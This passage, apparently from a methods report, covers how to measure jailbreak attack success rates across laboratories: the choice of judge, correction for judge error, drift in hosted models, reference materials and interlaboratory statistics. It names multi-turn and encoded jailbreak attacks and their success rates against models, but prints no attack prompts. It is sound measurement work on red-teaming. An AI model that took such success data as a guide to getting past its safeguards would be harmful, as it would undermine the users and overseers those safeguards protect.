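The choice of judge also reversed a comparison between models. According to the completion judge, an encoded attack against another defence succeeded on 22 of 100 goals for Qwen2.5 7B and 15 for Gemma. According to the guard model, it succeeded on 12 for Qwen and 25 for Gemma. The completion judge is probably closer to the usual meaning of a jailbreak, but the evidence for its accuracy is limited. One author's labels for 100 responses agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.68, but none of those responses came from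 the four models in the study or from repeated attempts.

Zhang and colleagues compared each multi-turn attack's own judge with a stricter rule that requires three judges to all agree. The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o with the attacks' original settings.

| Attack | Own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% |
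| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

FITD fell from third place to last, but GPT-5 was the most resistant of the four tested models to every attack under both rules. However, requiring judges to agree can still give the wrong result. If three judges each recognise 85% of real successes and err independently, all three will recognise only 61%. FITD may also have ranked lower because its lenient judge ended some conversations too early.

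The rescoring studies suggest that changing the judge affects rankings of attacks more than rankings of models. This is somewhat reassuring when models differ widely, but the reversal between Qwen and Gemma shows that models with similar results can still swap ranks.

### A correction that gives an impossible rate

The correction formula works only if the judge's error rates apply to the responses in the study. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is a useful test case because it reports both its judge's error rates and the rates measured with that judge.

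The judge is a group of models that check for a refusal and decode any encoded text. They then give the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harm as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Compared with human labels, the judge flagged 83.6% of violating responses (TPR) and 37.9% of safe ones (FPR). The developers had tuned it to miss few violations, even though this meant more false alarms.

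Under attack, the judge flagged 18.65% of all responses in the benchmark. The developers did not correct this rate, but their figures are enough to try:

a = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.1925 / 0.457 ≈ −0.42

A success rate of −42% is impossible. With an FPR of 37.9%, even models that never gave a violating response would have an observed success rate of about 37.9%. The benchmark's overall observed rate was half that, and the most successful category of attack reached only 35.7%. For plain requests, the observed rate was 11.08%, for which the formula would give −59%.

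Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap. The developers calibrated the judge on 859 labelled responses, and even if only 100 of them were safe, the FPR would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The margin could be somewhat wider because the responses came from only 15 goals.

The published error rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses. If the judge is at least as likely to flag a violating response as a safe one, its false positive rate cannot exceed the share of responses it flags, so its false positive rate on the attacked responses was at most about 19%.

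The calibration set used 10 attacks and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 goals and eight models, and two of the benchmark's attacks were missing from the calibration set. A different mix of safe responses could by itself change the judge's FPR. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of clear refusals and 50% of other safe responses. If clear refusals make up a quarter of the safe responses in the calibration set, the FPR there is 38%. If they make up three quarters in the benchmark, the FPR falls to 14%. We don't know whether this happened, and the TPR may have changed as well. The true rate could be close to zero or above 20%.

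Some researchers set negative estimates to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. This is reasonable if the observed rate falls slightly below the FPR by chance. Here it would give every category of attack a success rate of zero and hide the calibration problem.

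The human labels may also be unreliable. Nine people independently labelled 40 of the responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict. Reliability was lower for the two component scores, at 0.54 for acceptability and 0.63 for practical help, so people often agreed that a response was a violation without agreeing why. One person labelled the other 819 responses. If that person applied the standard unusually strictly or loosely, some of the errors attributed to the judge are the labeller's.

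### Calibrate the judge on the study's own responses

The procedure proposed here starts with a written criterion for success, because without one there is no way to tell whether the judge or a person is right when they disagree. The criterion should specify whether partial help counts, whether instructions that would not work count, and how to score a response that refuses and then helps. Prompt injection tests usually require less interpretation, because success is often an action recorded in the agent's log.

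People should then label a random sample of responses from the study itself, for every combination of model and attack. The sample must include responses the judge did not flag. Laboratories often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, which is efficient but requires weighting. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses. People label 50 of the flagged ones and find 40 successes, then label 50 of the unflagged ones and find one. Without weighting, the TPR appears to be 98% (40 of 41) and the FPR 17% (10 of 59). Scaling the labels up to all 1,000 responses gives about 80 successes among the flagged responses and 18 among the rest, so the TPR is 82% and the FPR 2.2%. The estimated true success rate is 9.8%. Using the unweighted error rates in the correction would give a success rate of −9%.

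At least two people, and preferably three, should label each response independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The laboratory should report how often they agreed before discussing their disagreements. Statistics that measure only a judge's consistency cannot replace these labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers whose correct marks were known. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so it could not distinguish the model's marking from perfect marking. Checking the model's marks against the correct ones showed that it credited 10.4% of points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of points that were present.

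Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each combination of model and attack takes a lot of work. With five models, four attacks, 200 responses per combination and three labellers per response, the labellers would have to give 12,000 verdicts. A laboratory could save effort by pooling combinations, but only if the labels rule out a difference in error rates large enough to affect the comparison. Finding no significant difference in a small sample does not rule out such a difference.

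For a best-of-K rate, people should check whole goals. They can remove false positives with little effort by reading the flagged responses for a goal until they find a real success. They also need to read all the responses for a random sample of goals on which the judge found nothing, since it may have missed some successes.

The uncertainty in the error rates belongs in the final result. If the calibration labels are independent of the responses being corrected, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

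√[Var(observed rate) + (1 − a)² × Var(FPR) + a² × Var(TPR)] / (TPR − FPR)

where Var is the square of each rate's own standard error. Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 responses. In a separate random sample, it catches 90 of 100 successes and wrongly flags 10 of 100 failures. The corrected rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 20%. An interval that ignored the uncertainty in the error rates would run from 9% to 16%.

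Labelling 300 more failures would narrow the margin from about 7 points to 5, while labelling 300 more successes would hardly change it. When success rates are low, most of the labels should therefore go to failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing labels between the two groups.

The formula treats responses as independent, but responses that belong to the same goal are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a bootstrap for a similar problem. To adapt it to an attack test, the laboratory would draw goals at random with replacement, recalculate the observed rate, draw new values of TPR and FPR from their likely ranges, and apply the correction. It would repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

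*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative that avoids dividing by TPR − FPR. In the simplest version, the laboratory takes the success rate that people find in a random sample, then adds the judge's rate in the full set minus its rate in the sample. If people find 12% successes in the sample, and the judge finds 20% in the sample and 21% in the full set, the estimate is 13%. This method needs fresh human labels for each model, but a model comparison should have those anyway.

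Before publishing, the laboratory should check that no observed rate is well below the judge's false positive rate (FPR), and that the judge returned a readable verdict on every response. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that the HarmBench scoring program records a failed call to the judge as "safe", so an interrupted connection can make a model look more secure than it is. The laboratory should also keep every response and the judge's exact version and instructions, because a hosted judge can change and someone may need to score the responses again.

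## Keep the tested model constant and prepare reference materials

A hosted model, like a hosted judge, can change during a study. In an interlaboratory test of drinking water, the organiser fills every bottle from one tank, but laboratories testing an AI model usually receive only a model name from the organiser and send their requests to the provider's servers. If their attack success rates differ, this may be because they tested different systems.

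### What a model name leaves open

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each model ID has fixed weights, the numbers set by training. But Anthropic can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes "minor differences in observable behavior". Differences that are minor for most users could matter in a security test, since a safety classifier may determine whether an attack gets through. For models older than the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic also accepts short aliases that point to the latest dated version, so two laboratories that use the same alias a month apart may test different weights.

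Providers may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which slightly changes the probabilities of the words in its responses. They may also change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Several companies may host the same open model, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model, and even within a provider.

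Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, to find out how often hosted models change without notice. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply. They flagged a change when the averages for two successive days differed far more than usual for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them to open models. The test detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked providers about some of the changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

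That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came independently at this rate, an eight-week study of five hosted models would have almost a 50% chance of encountering at least one. The risk for a real study depends on the provider, since the rates ranged from zero to 2.2 a year.

A later method needs only the text of the replies. At temperature 0, a model usually begins its reply to a given input with the same word every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for short inputs on which two first words are almost tied, so that the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words still appears. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these endpoints belonged to Together AI, which had announced in its public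 log that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so an organiser has little reason to skip them.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic* (2025), quotes the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but two laboratories testing on the same afternoon could still have sent different shares of their requests to faulty servers.

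### The audit by Zhu and Zhang

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether a hosted model gives the same answer to the same request. They had originally planned to study whether a model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be correct. Before collecting data, they registered how consistent the model's judgements had to be. The model didn't meet this requirement, so they never began the planned study.

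The two campaigns made 52,988 request attempts, but the main results come from much smaller samples. In one test, Zhu and Zhang had the model rank ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests at temperature 0, then sent the same requests again a day later. They had required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. An earlier version of the test had also failed, because the median correlation between repeated rankings in one session was 0.400, below the required 0.90. The technical records of both tests showed no sign of a problem.

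In a follow-up, the median agreement was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between sessions on different days, so the overnight wait did not cause the disagreement. Over five further days, the medians were 0.815 and 0.810. Rankings from the same 100 requests were also unstable at four providers. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration that handled the request, but it did not solve the problem.

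| Provider | Median same-day agreement | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.740 | None |
| Qwen | 0.775 | None |
| OpenAI | 0.850 | 19 different codes in one day |
| DeepSeek | 0.879 | One constant code |

For OpenAI, results from requests with the same fingerprint agreed no more often (0.854) than results from requests with different fingerprints (0.884). About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

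Server load is a plausible cause. A busy server processes requests from many users in batches, and batch size can affect how the arithmetic rounds. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result for any batch size. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.28% of repeated rankings disagreed, compared with 10.75% when eight other streams of requests were running, an 8.4-fold rise. These figures exclude malformed rankings. When those are counted as disagreements, as the preregistered rule required, the rate rises from 7.2% to 17.0%, or about 2.4-fold. The experiment covered one model on one server. It shows that load can produce instability of this size, but not that load caused the instability at the four providers.

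The audit covered rankings by judges and included no attacks, so its percentages do not apply to attack success rates (ASRs). A ranking of ten counts as changed if any two neighbours swap places, but in the next-day test, the top candidate stayed the same in 95 of 100 rankings and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. A yes-or-no verdict on an attack is more like one such pair than a whole ranking. An ASR is also an average over many responses, which vary anyway at normal temperatures. If instability only adds random variation, a larger sample reduces its effect. A change distorts the comparison if it shifts the average for one laboratory but not for another, and the audit did not measure such shifts.

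The finding about records does apply here, so a constant model name and fingerprint do not show that two laboratories tested the same system. The audit also applies fairly directly to hosted judges at temperature 0, and it shows the risk of setting a required level of agreement without a pilot. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have shown that neither of their thresholds could be met.

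### Keep a hosted model as constant as possible

Outsiders cannot freeze a hosted model, but they can limit the damage. We propose four controls for an interlaboratory study:

1. **Record the identity.** Use the full model ID, never an alias, and store the model name that comes back with each response. Zhu and Zhang suggest reporting whether a study relied on a name alone, a version pinned by the provider, or weights on the laboratory's own server.

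2. **Test the settings.** Providers' documentation contradicted the measured behaviour four times in the audit. In one case, a model exceeded a documented limit on response length 39-fold. Another provider refused requests at temperature 0.

3. **Run at the same time.** If one laboratory tests in March and another in May, an update in April will look like a difference between laboratories. All laboratories should work in the same few days and mix the order of models and attacks.

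4. **Send daily control prompts.** These should include neutral inputs and a few fixed attack prompts, because a new safety filter might block attacks without affecting the reply to "x". If the responses change, analyse the results from before and after separately.

For open models on commercial servers, a laboratory can also check whether the provider is running the named model. Honest providers use different system prompts and sampling settings, which can cause false alarms, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. A legitimate setting makes all the responses somewhat more or less likely under the named model, so the test detects a substitute model by finding individual responses that remain unusual under any setting. The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. When another model wrote 10% of the responses, the test detected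 it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model, so the control prompts should look like ordinary requests.

### How chemists make a reference material

According to ANSI's *ISO 33405:2024*, a reference material has property values that are uniform, stable and well enough established to calibrate an instrument or assess a method. ISO 17034 (ISO, 2016) sets the requirements for producers, with stricter ones for certified materials. ISO 33405, *Reference materials* (ISO, 2024), replaced ISO Guide 35 and explains the methods.

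To turn the tank of lead solution from the earlier example into a reference material, a producer would go through these steps:

1. **Homogeneity.** The producer picks bottles at random from the whole batch and measures each several times in a single run. If different bottles vary more than repeated measurements of one bottle, the excess is variation between bottles.

2. **Stability.** The producer checks whether the lead concentration changes over time. One design stores bottles in warm conditions for different periods, then moves them to conditions in which they no longer change and measures them all together. Drift in the instrument then cannot look like drift in the water.

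3. **Assigned value.** The producer determines the concentration and combines the uncertainties from the measurement, the differences between bottles and possible change in storage: u = √(u²ₘₑₐₛ + u²ₕₒₘ + u²ₛₜₐᵦ). With invented values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08 micrograms per litre, u is 0.14. Doubling it gives an interval of roughly 95%, so the certificate would read 10.0 ± 0.3.

4. **Expiry date.** The producer estimates from the stability results how long the certificate will hold, and keeps checking stored bottles.

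ISO has a procedure for quantities that depend on the measurement method, in which a network of competent laboratories determines the value. This procedure would suit an attack success rate (ASR). The three AI reference materials below are proposals.

### A frozen open model

A producer could distribute the weights of an open model with a software image, a complete copy of the programs needed to run the model. The package would also fix the settings and list the permitted hardware. A published hash, a short code calculated from a file, would let each laboratory confirm that its copy is intact. The certificate would give the model's attack success rate (ASR) under one full protocol, for example "one-shot rate 32% ± 5 points with prompt set P and judge J".

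Identical files can behave differently, as the effect of load in the audit shows. The producer should therefore treat each installation like a bottle of water and run the protocol several times on, say, ten machines, both idle and busy. If repeated runs on one machine have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and single runs on different machines have one of 2.5, the standard deviation between machines is √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 points. The producer includes this in the certificate's uncertainty.

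The hardware and software used to run the weights will become outdated, so the certificate should expire when laboratories can no longer get the permitted hardware or when the judge becomes unavailable. It may also be hard to specify everything that affects the results. For example, Zhu and Zhang could not record the graphics driver version on their own server.

A frozen model cannot learn the test prompts. Its main weakness as a reference material is that a laboratory that knows the certified rate can adjust its set-up until it gets that rate. *Towards defining reference materials for extracellular vesicle size, concentration, refractive index* (2020), a paper on tiny particles released by cells, advises against validating a method with the same material used to calibrate it. A laboratory could therefore set up its test with one frozen model, then check it with a second whose rate the organiser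 has not disclosed.

A closed model would be a poorer choice, because outsiders lose access when the provider retires it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but the commitment does not give laboratories a right to use it.

### Stored responses for checking judges

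Laboratories could use a set of stored responses to check whether a judge works as intended. The producer would certify each response as a success or failure under a written criterion and state how many people had agreed on the label. A laboratory would run its judge on the set and calculate the true and false positive rates. To measure a false positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the set would need about 750 responses that are real failures.

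Text can be copied exactly, so homogeneity matters only if laboratories receive different subsets. The producer would then have to show that the subsets are equally difficult to judge. To test stability, a new panel could relabel a sample each year without seeing the old labels. If the new panel often disagrees with the certificate, people may have begun to interpret the criterion differently. ISO 33405 does not cover the statistics for yes-or-no properties and refers producers to ISO 33406.

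Laboratories could also detect changes in a hosted judge by running it on the set at the start and end of a study. They should repeat each run several times, because Monteuuis and colleagues found that a judge's verdict on the same response can vary.

If the producer leaves out responses that people disagreed about, the set will be too easy and every judge will look better than it is. The set could also go out of date as new models and attacks produce different kinds of responses. The negative success rate calculated earlier for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* shows how badly error rates from one set can fit another. A certified set can therefore show that a judge is faulty or has changed, but it cannot replace human labels on the study's own responses.

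### A fixed set of attack prompts

Laboratories could also share a fixed set of attack prompts. Their success rate depends on the model they are used against, so the certificate would list their rates against several frozen models, such as 32% on one and 8% on another, with a hash of the text. If the producer divides the prompts into several versions of the test, the versions should have about the same success rate as each other on each frozen model. Agreement on one model would not be enough, because different prompts may work on different models.

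The text of an attack prompt stays the same, but its effect on hosted models can fade quickly, as GCG's did after JailbreakBench released its prompts. A laboratory that sees the success rate fall should first rerun the prompts on a frozen model. If the rate on that model is unchanged, the laboratory's set-up is probably not the cause.

The laboratory would still need to find out whether the new model resists attacks better in general or has only learned to resist these prompts. It could write fresh prompts of the same type and check their strength on frozen models. Suppose old and fresh prompts both succeed 20% of the time on last year's model, but on this year's model the old ones succeed 3% of the time and the fresh ones 15%. Then most of the apparent improvement is specific to the old prompts. Their certificate for use on new models should then expire, but they would still be useful for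 checking installations of frozen models.

### Publish the items or keep them secret

If a test's prompts are published, anyone can repeat it, but developers can also train on the prompts and attackers can use them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attack prompts, templates, code and detailed settings secret for both reasons. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions. Other researchers cannot repeat the measurement, so they have to trust the organiser or the auditors.

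Keeping the prompts completely secret would also defeat the purpose of an interlaboratory study, because nobody can estimate the variation between laboratories if only the organiser can run the prompts. At least the participating laboratories need access, under an agreement that forbids them to pass the prompts on. A laboratory that tests a hosted model sends every prompt to the model's provider, so the agreement should also cover providers and forbid them to train on the test traffic.

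An organiser could publish a practice set of prompts and keep a similar official set private. MLCommons divides the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety benchmark this way. Laboratories can use the practice set to find faults in their software, but not to confirm official results.

The organiser could also publish the hash of a secret prompt set before the study and release the prompts when the set expires. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had altered the set and repeat the test on frozen models. This addresses the risk of training on the prompts but not the risk of misuse, since an expired prompt may still work against older models still in use. Permanent controlled access is probably better for prompts with the most dangerous goals.

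Prompt sets that change regularly are harder to train on, but comparing results from different editions requires a link between them, such as prompts that appear in both. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a similar design in another field, in which 33 models rated the same reference set of comments and nine of them also rated a larger set.

Suppose each edition has 500 prompts, 100 of them common to both. Model X, tested with the first edition, has a rate of 10% on the common prompts and 12% on the others. Model Y, tested with the second, has rates of 10% and 18%. Because the models have equal rates on the common prompts, Y's higher rate on the others suggests that the second edition's new prompts are stronger, not that Y is weaker. But with one response per prompt, two models whose true rates are both 10% could differ by about 8 points on 100 prompts by chance, so the link between the editions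 is weak.

Developers have also had the longest time to learn the common prompts. Running both editions on several frozen models would give a safer link, because those models cannot have changed between editions. This method still assumes that a stronger edition is stronger by a similar degree against all models.

### Can an old model stand in for a frontier model?

Frozen open models will usually be older and weaker than the frontier models that readers want to compare, so they may lack what chemists call *commutability*. A reference material is commutable if the results of two measurement methods have the same relationship on it as on ordinary samples. For example, two blood tests may agree on fresh samples from patients but disagree on a processed reference serum, because the processing affects one of the tests. A laboratory that used the serum to correct its results would make them worse.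 ISO gives only brief guidance on when producers need to assess commutability, without technical details.

A result in *Depth, Not Breadth* shows how this could happen in AI security. The guard model's rate was 10 points below the completion judge's on Qwen but 10 points above it on Gemma. If a laboratory using the guard model took Qwen as its reference and added 10 points to all its results, its disagreement with the completion judge on Gemma would double to 20 points. Qwen and Gemma are similar in size and age. A frontier model differs much more from an old open model, for instance in how coherently it writes and whether it can finish an agent's task. It may also have safety filters that the frozen package lacks.

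To test commutability, an organiser can have two laboratories use their usual set-ups to measure about ten current models and the proposed reference. If the difference between the laboratories' results for the reference falls within the range of differences for the current models, this gives some support for using the reference to correct results. If it falls outside that range, the laboratories should use the reference only to check their work.

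An old model is still useful for checking a laboratory's setup, because a wrong rate on it can reveal a faulty installation, lost responses or a broken judge before anyone spends money on the main test. *Towards defining reference materials for extracellular vesicle size, concentration, refractive index* notes that a material for calibration need not resemble real samples in every respect. But a correct rate on Llama-2 would be weak evidence that a laboratory can measure a frontier model accurately. A study should therefore include several frozen models, including the strongest open model available, and run old and new reference models side by side before retiring any.

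## Run the interlaboratory study and compute the spread between laboratories

Once the protocol, the judge and the frozen models are ready, an organiser can measure how much the results depend on the laboratory. Two standards describe how to do this for ordinary measurements, and using them for attack success rates (ASRs) is a proposal. One is the second part of ISO 5725, which ISO reissued in December 2025 with minor corrections. ASTM, a standards body best known for materials testing, published the other, *Standard Practice for Conducting an Interlaboratory Study*, in 2022 and has since issued a newer edition. ASTM's procedure does not cover tests whose result is a category, but it lets laboratories score yes-or-no outcomes as one or zero and report the average, as an ASR does.

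### Choose the laboratories, models and repeats

In the basic design, every laboratory tests every item, here a model, the same number of times. The results form a table with a row for each laboratory and a column for each model.

ASTM recommends 30 or more laboratories but accepts that this may be impractical. It requires acceptable results from at least six for a final precision statement, so a study should start with at least eight in case some drop out. The organiser should not pick only the best laboratories, because the study should represent those that will use the test in practice. ISO counts each combination of operator, equipment and site as a laboratory, so one site can provide several. Horwitz's stricter definition, which requires separate management and facilities, suits AI tests better.

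**Models.** ASTM asks for at least three materials with different levels of the measured property, and six or more if the conclusions are to apply broadly. An attack study could use three frozen models with ASRs of roughly 5%, 25% and 60%. It could also include a hosted model, with the controls described earlier.

ASTM calculates precision from test results, the final figures that laboratories report, and not from the observations behind them. If the protocol defines the result as the attack success rate over 200 goals, a repeat is another run of the whole test, including any search for attack prompts. Averaging three responses per goal into one rate still produces only one result.

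ISO requires laboratories to carry out repeats as independently as if they were testing different materials. For an AI model, this means switching off any cache of earlier responses and changing the random seed, since otherwise the second run may just duplicate the first. ASTM considers three or four repeats enough for most tests and advises putting any remaining effort into more laboratories and materials.

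*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this advice with a simulation of AI models rating short texts by language learners. With one model and one wording of the instructions, increasing the number of runs from one to five raised a reliability coefficient, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.74 to 0.78. Using three models with one run each instead raised it to 0.87. Because the data are simulated, the sizes of these gains do not carry over to attack tests.

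A study with eight laboratories, three models, three repeats and 200 goals needs 14,400 responses if each goal gets one.

### Pilot the protocol and keep the raw records

ASTM strongly recommends a ruggedness test before the study, in which one laboratory varies the conditions to find out which ones affect the result. In an attack test, it might vary the temperature, the maximum response length and the wording of the judge's instructions. If doubling the maximum length raises the ASR by six points, the protocol has to fix that length.

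All laboratories should then pilot the protocol on one model. ASTM warns that many interlaboratory studies were "essentially worthless" because the participants had too little practice with the method. ISO does not allow practice on the official samples, so the pilot should use a separate set of goals.

During the main study, ASTM has each laboratory send its raw data, a log of unusual events and a questionnaire about its equipment and procedure. For an attack test, the raw data could have one row per response, with the goal, the full prompt, the model ID that the provider returned, the settings, the time, the response, the verdict and any failed calls. The organiser should check these records as they arrive, while a laboratory can still repeat a faulty run.

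ASTM's worked example shows how much a small recording error can matter. Eight laboratories measured glucose in blood serum, and for one sample, laboratory 4 reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69. ASTM later corrected these results, and its recalculated statistics match a second reading of 138.30, so the error was probably a single digit. The correction lowers the standard deviation between results from different laboratories from 3.48 to 2.15. In an attack test, recording a batch of failed calls as refusals could have a similar effect.

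### Split the variation into its parts

ISO's model for the results on one item is

result = general mean + laboratory effect + random error

or y = m + B + e. The laboratory effect B is the same each time a laboratory repeats the test, while the error e changes. Suppose p laboratories each run the test n times on one model. The organiser calculates three variances:

- The repeatability variance, s²ᵣ, is the average of the variances that the laboratories find among their own repeats.
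- The between-laboratory variance is s²_L = s²ₘ − s²ᵣ/n, where s²ₘ is the variance of the p laboratory averages.
- The reproducibility variance is s²_R = s²_L + s²ᵣ. It describes single results from different laboratories.

The second formula includes a subtraction because the averages of identical laboratories would still differ a little by chance. If the laboratories agree very well, s²_L can be negative, and ASTM then sets it to zero.

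### Screen the results

Suppose six laboratories each test model A once on the same 200 goals (all figures are invented).

| Laboratory | Successes | ASR | Difference from mean | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.18 | −0.06 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.25 | +0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 42 | 0.21 | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 68 | 0.34 | +0.10 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 48 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

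The mean is 0.24. The squared differences add up to 0.0150, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.0030, or a standard deviation of 0.055.

Mandel's h, in the last column, is a laboratory's difference from the mean divided by this standard deviation. For six laboratories, ASTM's limit for investigating a value is ±1.92, which a given laboratory would exceed by chance 0.5% of the time. The formula behind that limit gives ±1.87 at the 1% level and ±1.66 at the 5% level. Laboratory 5, at 1.83, exceeds only the 5% limit.

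Grubbs' test checks whether the most extreme laboratory is an outlier. Its statistic here is also 1.83, but its 5% limit is higher, at 1.89, because any of the six laboratories could have been the most extreme by chance. Laboratory 5 therefore passes Grubbs' test.

Neither test is very sensitive with so few laboratories, because an extreme result also increases the standard deviation that it is divided by. With six laboratories, h can never exceed 5/√6 = 2.04, even if one laboratory reports 100% and the others 20%.

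A chi-squared test is more informative here because it compares the differences with the chance variation expected from 200 yes-or-no outcomes. The statistic is 16.4, well above the 5% limit of 11.1, so the laboratories probably do differ. Without laboratory 5, the statistic falls to 3.5, below the new limit of 9.5, so almost all the evidence for a difference comes from that laboratory.

Two further tests check whether any laboratory's own repeats vary too much. They need at least two runs per laboratory, so the six results above are not enough. Suppose instead that each laboratory runs the test three times, and that the standard deviation of the three rates is 2 points at five laboratories and 7 points at the sixth. Mandel's k is a laboratory's standard deviation divided by the repeatability standard deviation:

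k = 7 / √[(5 × 2² + 7²) / 6] = 2.06

This is above ASTM's limit of 1.98. Cochran's test divides the largest variance by the sum of all the variances, which gives 49/69 = 0.71. That is above the limit of 0.62 at the 5% level but below the limit of 0.72 at the 1% level. The two statistics contain the same information, since Cochran's equals k²/p, but the standards set different limits. An interrupted connection during one of the runs could cause such a result.

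ASTM also recommends comparing h across all the items. If one laboratory is above the mean for every model while the others are nearly all below it, the organiser should investigate that laboratory, even if no single value is beyond the limit.

### Estimate the spread

Each laboratory ran the test only once, so the repeatability variance has to come from an assumption. If the 200 outcomes were independent and each had a 24% chance of success, the binomial variance of the rate would be

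0.24 × 0.76 / 200 = 0.00091

The between-laboratory variance is then 0.0030 − 0.00091 = 0.0021, and its square root is about 0.046. The reproducibility standard deviation is √0.0030 = 0.055.

The difference between two results has twice the variance of one result, so it exceeds about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) standard deviations of a single result only 5% of the time. Two laboratories may therefore differ by about 15 percentage points (2.8 × 0.055) before the difference is surprising. For two runs at one laboratory, the limit is about 8.4 points (2.8 × 0.030).

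A laboratory that publishes a single ASR usually gives a margin of error based only on the number of goals. For laboratory 2, that margin would be about 6 percentage points either way, but it would leave out the larger source of variation, which is the difference between laboratories. Testing 2,000 goals instead of 200 would lower the reproducibility standard deviation only from 0.055 to about 0.047, because the difference between laboratories would remain.

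The estimate of 0.055 is very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the reproducibility standard deviation runs from about 0.034 to 0.134. The threshold for a surprising difference could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 38 points. If eight laboratories had given the same standard deviation, the interval would be 0.036 to 0.111, and with 30 laboratories it would be 0.044 to 0.074. Kishore's simulation has the same problem. Its estimate of one variance, 0.077, is based on only three models and has an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

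Excluding laboratory 5 would lower the mean to 22% and the limit for two laboratories from 15 points to about 8. The estimate of between-laboratory variance would be slightly negative and therefore set to zero. Only five laboratories would remain, one fewer than ASTM's minimum. The organiser should therefore exclude laboratory 5 only if its records show a departure from the protocol, and should publish the results with and without it.

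### Why real repeats are needed

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. With 200 goals, the binomial standard deviation of the ASR is 3.5 percentage points at a rate of 50% but only 1.0 percentage point at 2%. A single repeatability figure for all models would be misleading, so the organiser should calculate variances separately for each model.

The binomial formula has another problem if all laboratories use the same list of goals. It treats each run as a fresh sample in which every outcome has the same chance of success. But a repeat uses the same goals, and some of them succeed every time or never. Those goals add nothing to the differences between runs. If pⱼ is the probability of success on goal j, the variance of the rate between repeats is

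(1/n²) × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where n is now the number of goals. Suppose that 30 of the 200 goals always succeed, 134 never do, and 36 succeed half the time. The average rate is 24%, as before, but the variance is 36 × 0.25 / 200² = 0.000225. The standard deviation is 1.5 points, half the binomial figure of 3.0.

Using the true variance between repeats instead of the binomial figure leaves the reproducibility standard deviation at 0.055, because it comes directly from the six results. But the standard deviation between laboratories rises from 0.046 to 0.053. The other five laboratories also no longer seem to agree, because the variance of their results is 0.00075, more than three times the true variance between repeats. The binomial assumption would have hidden this second, smaller laboratory effect, because the binomial variance is larger than 0.00075.

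Measurements on programming tests suggest that an error of this size is realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. For conclusions about these 99 problems, the binomial formula typically gave an interval about twice as wide as it should have been. For conclusions about new problems, pooling all five runs as if they were independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been.

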